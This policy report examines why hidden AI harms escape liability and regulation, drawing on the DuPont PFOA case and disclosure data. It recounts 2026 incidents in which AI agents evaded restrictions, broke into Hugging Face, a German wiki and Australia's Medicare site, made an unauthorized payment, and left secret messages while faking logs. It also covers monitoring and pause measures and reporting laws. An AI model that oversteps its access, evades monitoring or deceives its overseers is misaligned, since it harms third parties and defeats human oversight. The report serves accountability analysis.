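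Most cases of even well-known harms stay out of public view. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in Americans who came to them for support. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that the 12 represented about 10,000 to 110,000 cases. Only six of the 12 described individual people. Most of the total presumably came from three entries that summarized many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Reporters and lawyers could find people like Raine, but they needed the company's data to get any idea of how many cases there were.

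Harms to children face an additional obstacle. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that none of its 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account, because a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform reported each one.

Some harms, such as those from deepfakes, get plenty of publicity, but often no single company can recall the tool or pay for the damage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts deepfakes with self-driving cars. Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving after a fatal crash in 2018, whereas deepfake software had spread through thousands of copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before any authority was in a position to govern it.

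### When liability fails

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that four conditions determine when society can leave safety to lawsuits and when it needs regulation.

- Knowledge: a company often knows more than officials do about its own risks and what it would cost to reduce them. Liability lets the company choose the precaution, while a regulator may demand the wrong one.
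- Ability to pay: if the harm could exceed everything a company owns, the company has too little to lose, and liability is too weak.
- Escape from suit: if victims are unlikely to sue, or can't identify who hurt them, liability is again too weak.
- Administrative cost: courts have work to do only after someone suffers harm, while regulators must also check companies that never hurt anyone.

The first and last conditions usually favor liability, and the other two favor regulation. Shavell concluded that significant hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation.

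A company can avoid being sued even when everyone knows what it did. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes a case in which a company skips a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, because each victim would lose less than the cost of suing and so nobody sues. Suppose a faulty AI system costs a million people $500 each, the developer could have prevented this for $5 a person, and a lawsuit costs $5,000. The developer saves $5 million by leaving the public with $500 million in losses. A class action can solve this by combining the claims, as in the writers' suit against Anthropic over pirated books, but someone first has to discover the loss.

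In theory, courts can make up for the cases they miss by raising damages in the cases they hear. If a company has to pay for a harm *h* only with probability *q*, damages of *h*/*q* restore its full incentive to prevent the harm. With a one-in-50 chance of having to pay, the damages for that $500 million loss would be $25 billion. Few companies have the assets to pay that much, which limits how far raising damages can help. If nobody can detect the harm, *q* is zero and no amount of damages can restore the incentive.

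Proving the cause is another obstacle. Shavell explains that under ordinary liability rules, a polluter must pay only for the cancers it caused. Without that limit, a company could face so many claims that it would abandon useful production. But when a disease has several possible causes and no test can tell them apart, the same rule can leave every victim without a case.

For hidden AI risks, Shavell's conditions for choosing between liability and regulation conflict. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favors liability, but they can also expect to escape many lawsuits, which favors regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally best, because each makes up for some of what the other misses. Using both works less well when only the developer knows about the danger, because officials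 can't write rules to prevent a harm they don't know about.

### DuPont's choice in 1984

From 1951, the American company DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make the nonstick coating Teflon. By 2003, its West Virginia plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the environment. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstruct the company's reasoning from thousands of internal documents that came out through lawsuits.

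DuPont had many warnings about PFOA. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA did not break down in nature and built up in the human body. In 1981, after a study found defects in the fetuses of exposed rats, DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved women of childbearing age out of the unit but did not alert the authorities or the local community. In 1984 it quietly sent employees to collect tap water from homes and public fountains, and found PFOA in nearby towns' drinking water.

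That May, the heads of DuPont's businesses met to choose between giving up PFOA, installing equipment to burn it, and carrying on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using it, but they chose to carry on, and the company later more than doubled its production. According to the meeting memo, an incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 money and the health costs for 70,000 nearby residents at at least $369 million, excluding environmental damage. If the incinerator had worked, DuPont could have prevented almost $20 of harm for every dollar it spent.

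DuPont eventually paid. The last column of this table converts each payment to its 1984 value, using the 9.8 percent annual rate that Shapira and Zingales apply.

| Year | Reason for payment | Amount | Approximate value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| 2005 | Class action over drinking water, including a health study and medical monitoring | $457 million | $64 million |
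| 2005 | Failure to disclose information to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | About 3,500 personal injury suits | $670 million | $31 million |

More than $1.1 billion in penalties was worth only about $100 million to a DuPont manager deciding in 1984. The largest payment came after 33 years, which cut its value by more than 95 percent, whereas a four-year delay hardly weakened the threat of a lawsuit for the hypothetical developer weighing extra testing.

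Spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million penalty makes financial sense only if the chance of having to pay is at least 19 percent. Shapira and Zingales can't tell what odds the managers had in mind, but they doubt that anyone would have guessed so high. The case began with a family of farmers whose cattle had died and who had been dismissed by local regulators. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies, noticed one passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. A DuPont lawyer had held workshops on how to avoid leaving a written record of PFOA's effects, but the lawyer's own emails survived on company servers. Other companies were hiding risks too. When the EPA offered a limited amnesty in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

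The 19 percent figure depends on managers having correctly foreseen the penalties, and it leaves out any loss of reputation, which would lower the break-even odds. The documents also don't clearly show that executives knowingly chose to harm people. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, though the memo omitted important findings. DuPont then chose not to study the chemical further, which prolonged the uncertainty about its health effects.

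Hiding the danger was profitable for DuPont because it made a penalty less likely and delayed it. The managers were also personally safe. When the news broke in the early 2000s, those involved in the 1980s had died or retired, or the press didn't mention them. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties alone might have made things worse, by giving the company more reason to suppress what it knew.

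DuPont could afford to pay, so the problem lay in Shavell's other conditions. Residents did not know about PFOA, and those with kidney cancer would have struggled to prove what caused it. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists, set up under the class action settlement, linked the chemical to six diseases. Regulation also failed for lack of information. The 1976 law on toxic chemicals exempted chemicals already in use from its stricter requirements and relied on manufacturers to report dangers, so a company that avoided testing had less to report.

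AI companies could find it even easier to keep such a secret. PFOA stayed in the water and in people's blood, where scientists could measure it decades later. But the only evidence of what a chatbot told people, or of how a model ranked them, may be on the developer's servers, where the developer can delete it.

### What companies tell investors

DuPont's payments might seem to support the idea that harm to others eventually costs a company money, and US securities law relies on a similar assumption. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. Under this standard, known as financial materiality, a danger to the public counts only if it could cost the company money. A broader standard, impact materiality, would also require companies to report risks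 to other people that may never cost the company money.

*Whose Risks Count?* tested how many AI harms companies disclose under the financial standard. The researchers used language models to sort AI incidents, and the warnings in company filings, into 24 types of risk. They then checked whether each company's filings had mentioned the type of risk involved in its incidents. They had filings from both before and after the incident in 1,901 cases.

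| Kind of harm | Incidents | Share whose risk type the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security weaknesses | 796 | 67% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 169 | 2% |
| All matched incidents, including other kinds | 1,901 | 50% |

The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, fewer than 2 percent, even though a vague warning that AI might produce false information counted as disclosure of any incident of that type.

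Companies have become much more open about AI in general. The share of incidents whose risk type they never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But for social system harms, that share was 99 percent before 2024 and has been 96 percent since. Thirteen companies had both social system harms and system failures, and they too had warned investors about system failures far more often, so the gap doesn't just reflect which companies had which failures.

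Harm that falls on everyone is not financially material to a company because it gives no individual a reason to make the company pay. If a search engine makes the news slightly less reliable for a whole country, no reader can show a loss worth suing over, and few will stop using the search engine. Discrimination and invasions of privacy have identifiable victims who can complain or sue, and companies disclosed those risks in somewhat under half of cases. Even when companies disclose a risk, they often describe themselves as the victim. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 383 incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations, and for 245 of those, they named only themselves as harmed in their filings.

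The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. Some companies may not have reported a financial risk they faced, and an incident that would alarm a small company's investors may be too minor for Alphabet to mention. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the commission, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

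### Does news coverage distort priorities?

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a teenager shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. US network news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, on a quieter news day, a storm of similar size in India had received both coverage and relief.

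In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tested whether news coverage affects US disaster relief, using 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. The worst disasters attract both reporters and aid, so they isolated the effect of coverage by looking at competing news unrelated to a disaster's severity, such as the Olympic Games. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive US relief. It needed three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day.

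The type of disaster mattered even more. The networks covered about 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 percent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. For every person killed by a volcano, an estimated 38,920 people had to die in a food shortage to give the two events an equal chance of coverage. The direction of this difference is much more certain than the figure, which is an extrapolation. Only 38 of the disasters were food shortages, and ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points, so the formula needs several tenfold increases in deaths to close the gap.

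No comparable study of AI policy seems to exist. The EU decided to ban "nudification" tools while postponing rules for credit scoring and other high-risk systems. This looks similar, but lawmakers had other reasons for the delay, including pressure from businesses.

Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days, which provides a fuller record to compare with AI news. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press. From 2019 to early 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month and the database no more than four incidents. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for delays in news reports hardly raised the correlation. Someone relying on the news would have missed most of the rises and falls in collisions.

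Abraham and colleagues recommend automated tools to flag "viral but low-severity cases", so that officials don't give them too much weight. Their comparison doesn't show how often such cases crowd out more serious ones. The state's figures include minor bumps, so reporters may have been right to ignore many of the collisions. A better test would compare coverage with the severity of injuries. Novelty probably distorts attention as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that fading interest in familiar AI failures now hides more incidents than growing public attention reveals. If so, a serious failure could drop out of the news because it has become common, even while trivial new ones go viral.

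### When attention reflects real concern

News coverage is still a partial guide to what matters. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 123 countries and found that foreign news favors earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods and droughts, but coverage is also strongly related to the number of deaths. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the research, international coverage rises sharply once a disaster has killed about 20 people.

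The public may also have good reasons to rank harms differently from an expert who adds up losses. Many people would be angrier about a chatbot that undresses children in photographs than about small errors in millions of credit scores, even if the errors cost more in total. That anger reflects a judgment about dignity and cruelty, and elected officials should take it seriously. Eisensee and Strömberg acknowledge that officials who don't have to respond to the news can make steadier decisions, but that voters then have less control over them.

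Visible cases can also reveal hidden ones. Ofcom found the fault in X's age gate while investigating the Grok scandal, and OpenAI publicized the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations on the day Raine's parents sued.

But public concern can't explain why a disaster during the Olympics gets less help, since the Games change neither the victims' needs nor the public's values. It is also no guide to harms people haven't heard about. The people drinking PFOA in 1984 would surely have been concerned, but DuPont did not tell them it had found the chemical in their water.

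## How have AI safety failures that outsiders could not see been handled?

OpenAI fixed several safety failures in 2026 that nobody outside the company could see, which is more than one would expect from a company that cared only about money. But its broadest safety changes, and almost all of its disclosures, came after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July and the attack became public.

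By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misalignment, in which a model ignored instructions or did something its developer had not authorized and would not have wanted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened while OpenAI was training or testing its agents. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but they could not observe these systems. The earliest case dates from January and the latest from October 6. Most are from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

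The last column of the table gives whether OpenAI changed something before outsiders knew about that particular failure.

| Failure | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI acted | OpenAI disclosed | Others reported | Change came first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model evaded restrictions | During staff use | Suspended access, then restored it weeks before July 20 | July 20 | After the disclosure | Yes |
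| Attack on Hugging Face, July 10–12 | Early signs in late May; alert on July 19 | Partial repair July 5–8; shutdown from July 19 | July 21 | July 16 | Mostly no |
| Posts on a German wiki | Weeks before September | Unclear | September 5 | By September 4 | Unclear |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal, June 19 | By August 12 | New general controls by August 18 | September 10, to the agency | September 24 | Yes |
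| Three other June cases | August or September | New general controls by October | Mid-October | October 16 | Yes |
| Agent reached a public chatbot, September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Same day | September 25 | September 25–26 | Yes |

Four of the six answers are yes, but only the first of those changes clearly predates the Hugging Face attack.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the best evidence that the company acts without outside pressure. Staff were trying out a model built to work alone for long periods, and it sometimes got around its restrictions. OpenAI suspended their access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that could pause a session. It restored access several weeks before publishing this account. The model had posted some of its work on a public website against instructions, so a few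 outsiders had seen the result, but they probably didn't know how it got there. OpenAI also had a practical reason to fix the problem, because it wanted its staff to use the model.

OpenAI handled another set of warnings much worse. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with the next problem did not realize how significant it was. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it by July 8 and resumed its tests, and the agents regained internet access that day. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

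On July 16, Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on July 20 and admitted its role the next day.

In early July, OpenAI acted because the agents had interrupted its work. It fixed the interruption but missed the more dangerous behavior behind it, which had not yet done the company much harm. A developer that fixes failures because they threaten its own work may therefore fix only what disrupts that work.

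OpenAI changed much more after the attack. It immediately stopped some uses of its most advanced models in research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had also paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold.

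OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It later calculated that the new system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. So OpenAI already had much of the technology, but extended the monitoring only after an accident had made the danger obvious.

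OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune (2026). A second reason it gave was Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. An internal policy committed the company to pausing development if a model reached that level. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing Astra's release, and it had voluntarily informed the White House (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

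Nobody outside OpenAI could have known how Astra performed in its tests, so this is an example of a developer acting on a hidden risk. OpenAI's judgment about Astra doesn't explain the whole response, because the company had begun restricting its research in July, before it made that judgment. It had also published the policy in advance, which made the policy more embarrassing to ignore. But developers can easily withdraw such promises. In February, Anthropic dropped a similar commitment to pause training.

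### What made OpenAI disclose more?

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Reuters also reported the story that week, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026). In *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, Collins (2026) accuses the company of keeping quiet about what it knew. OpenAI had described its agents' behavior at length on August 26 without mentioning the wiki.

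The company admitted on September 5 that it had not disclosed the episode. According to Gizmodo, it wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events.

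OpenAI released six more cases on September 16 and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The timing is strong evidence that exposure sped up disclosure. OpenAI promised new rules the day after outsiders published what it had left out, though it may already have been planning some of them.

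Some of the cases could easily have stayed hidden. In June, a model found details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and used the wallet to make an unauthorized payment, which OpenAI did not discover until September. In another case, an agent got around a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader that scored the agent's work during training did not consistently mark this as wrong, and rewarding a model for breaking rules makes it more likely to break them again. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading.

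### The Medicare breach

The breach of a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, has the most complete timeline of these cases because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on those messages.

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

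Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage." He complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the breach, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026).

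Albanese's announcement on September 24, Australian time, came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last 14. Better detection would have saved more time than faster disclosure, but the 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government website and had not told the people who could repair it. The controls OpenAI introduced in August made another breach by its own agents less likely but did nothing to stop anyone else from using the same weakness.

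OpenAI needed time to confirm what had happened, and announcing the weakness publicly before Services Australia had fixed it could have helped criminals. But neither concern required OpenAI to wait a month before sending a private warning.

The disclosure had effects that OpenAI's internal repairs could not have had. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 other organizations about misaligned agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

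### The September pause and the rules that followed

*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes how an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions on September 20 and used a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company blocked the route at two points and abandoned the training run. In May, by contrast, a team saw agents reach the internet and the warning led to no action.

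IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models. The company resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so the pause began on the day of the failure. The public heard about it on September 25.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to stop a few hours after another disclosure that day. OpenAI had said it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. If Radar Digital's count is right, the pause was already five days old and cannot have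 been a reaction to that news, though the announcement of the pause may have been.

Three days later, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its own researchers had raised. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update to let staff doubts stop a release, and this is a rare public example of that happening. The delay was also well timed, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day.

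The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company published fuller rules on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its models now train without an internet connection, a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reported. An outside review also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then widened its coverage.

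These structural changes go much further into how a developer trains and tests its models than anything courts or regulators obtained in the cases described earlier, but they are voluntary. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees developers will give themselves enough time in future. OpenAI has started letting outsiders check some of its work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, including Transluce and the evaluation group METR, that will assess its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

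### Have other developers disclosed similar failures?

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems outside a test, 北京商报 reports. The tests took place at outside partners, where the network isolation was misconfigured. Two of the affected companies did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

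Those two companies could not have complained to a reporter or sued over an intrusion they had not noticed, so Anthropic could probably have kept silent. Its disclosure is good evidence that a developer will sometimes reveal a failure it could have hidden. But Anthropic carried out the review in the same two months that the Hugging Face attack was in the news. It may have started the review because of that attack, or because it expected others to ask whether its own models had done the same.

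It is less clear what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed. Condon said in late September that several other AI companies had made disclosures. xAI's explanations of Grok's behavior in 2025 concerned posts the public had already seen. A developer that has published nothing may have had no such failures, may not have searched its old runs as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or may have searched and kept the results private.

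The reports that developers publish with new models, often called system cards, don't fill this gap. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, for example, described the model attempting blackmail in a fictional scenario that researchers had designed to test for misbehavior. Such results can be alarming and useful, but they reveal little about how a developer handles a failure it did not plan.

### Do developers act unprompted or because they expect exposure?

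Developers have good reasons to fix hidden failures without outside pressure. An agent that cheats on a test gives its developer a false idea of what it can do. An agent that breaks out can damage the developer's own systems, and in July OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment." A company cannot easily sell agents that ignore instructions, so safety and commercial interest partly coincide. DuPont had no such incentive, because PFOA worked well for making Teflon regardless of its effects on people living nearby.

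The dates also fit a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI searched old runs and warned the victims to get ahead of the next report. It set up its disclosure page after the Hugging Face attack, promised a framework a day after researchers exposed the wiki takeover, and emailed Services Australia five days after that. Its agents had left traces on other people's websites, where anyone might find them.

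The first explanation fits the repairs better, and the second fits the disclosures better. OpenAI suspended the long-running model before the July attack, and it responded to the September 20 failure within minutes. It was much slower to tell anyone about the wiki or Medicare, even after it knew about them.

But this judgment covers only the failures that became public. Like an incident database, OpenAI's list leaves out the failures it fixed quietly and any it found and ignored, so the list can't show which explanation is right. By the time OpenAI had published 19 cases, it had warned more than 100 organizations. One case can affect many organizations, so the list could still be complete, but outsiders can't check.

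The record is also short. OpenAI published every case on its disclosure page after the July attack, when reporters and officials were already watching. It might behave differently once they lose interest.

### Did the September resignation change anything?

Public concern about AI surged in September 2026 after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The resignation seems to have influenced what executives said, but it did not clearly change any developer's practices.

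The best evidence of an effect concerns OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss a joint voluntary pause with rival developers. Siddiqui linked this caution to viral warnings from former researchers, probably including Coxon's, and to resignations and security disclosures. Axios reported that OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff of its own by mid-August, so Coxon's departure was one of many. In a policy post that month, OpenAI also promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, including when development should slow or stop, though this promise and Altman's remarks were both statements of intent.

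The changes OpenAI made that month have more direct explanations. The wiki report led to the disclosure rules, a monitoring alert led to the pause, and researchers' concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman had already said soon after the August pause that it was "a good time to slow down."

The resignation might still have made OpenAI quicker to stop work on its most capable models. The company considered the September 20 failure less serious than earlier ones, yet it paused that work for 11 days. Public alarm could explain such a strong reaction, but so could an agent escaping again only weeks after OpenAI tightened its controls.

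Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training, according to 北京商报. The newspaper describes these steps as a response to the three Claude incidents, which Anthropic had found by the end of August.

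## What could make hidden risks costly to developers before they cause visible harm?

Developers would face greater consequences for hidden risks if they had to report failures, give outside auditors access, or pay for dangers that had not yet caused a disaster. California and the EU already require some reports, but California officials decided that the state's law did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Such rules would matter less if visible failures exposed most dangers in time, as some people expect.

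### Can society wait for a warning shot?

OpenAI has long defended gradual release. In 2023 Sam Altman argued that releasing steadily more capable systems lets developers learn from small mistakes and gives governments time to adapt. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users supports this argument, because users noticed the problem within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it.

Others expect a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten officials but small enough to recover from. The Hugging Face attack had some of this effect. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress had called the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. In September 2026 Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill, according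 to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, proposes wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. It would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are recommendations, and most would presumably need new legislation, but a few months of incidents persuaded Newsom to go further than two years of argument had.

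Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that trial and error cannot work if nobody survives the first serious error. A system with dangerous aims might also behave well while it is weak, so small releases would not reveal the danger. OpenAI's agents are some evidence against this second worry, because they misbehaved clumsily enough for people to catch them, but nobody can count the failures that a model successfully concealed.

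Gradual release also tests only what a developer releases. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that developers will often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and OpenAI had switched off the usual filters to measure how well the model could hack, so users could not have discovered the danger by trying the product.

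Officials may also respond too narrowly. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered requiring developers to prove such models safe before release. But the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS. After the Grok scandal, the EU banned tools that undress people in pictures but postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

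Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety bill, told Mission Local that national security officials plan for attacks in advance. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy and rules made too late may leave people unprotected. Reporting laws are meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence before officials have to decide on stricter rules. That makes them a reasonable first step even for people who doubt the worst predictions, as long as the laws cover the right events.

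### What must developers report?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Both laws also define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way, as does Illinois's SB 315. The law firm Davis Polk lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and this leads to death or injury.
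- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, results in harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

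The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the Act.

| Law | Enforceable from | Deadline | Report goes to | Regular summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to a suitable authority such as the police | Yearly and anonymized, from January 2027 |
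| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same urgent cases | Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California | Yearly and anonymized, from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The European Commission's AI Office | None required |

The EU code requires the most detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer has to describe the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and its repairs. It then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The shortest deadlines are two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A California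 report only has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement", and say whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. An official could learn from such a report that something had gone wrong, but not how to prevent it.

The Hugging Face attack showed the limits of the state definition. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and doubted that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On August 10 a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". An outside investigation published later that month found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make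 deception much easier to argue, but the state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, which is that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They argue that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better. They also object that a developer may have to investigate an event to learn whether it meets these conditions, even though reporting is meant to produce that information. They would instead require developers to report surprising events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed.

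SB 53 has one provision that directly addresses hidden risks. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that, without minimum requirements, companies have a reason to assess less. DuPont followed the same logic when it chose not to study PFOA further.

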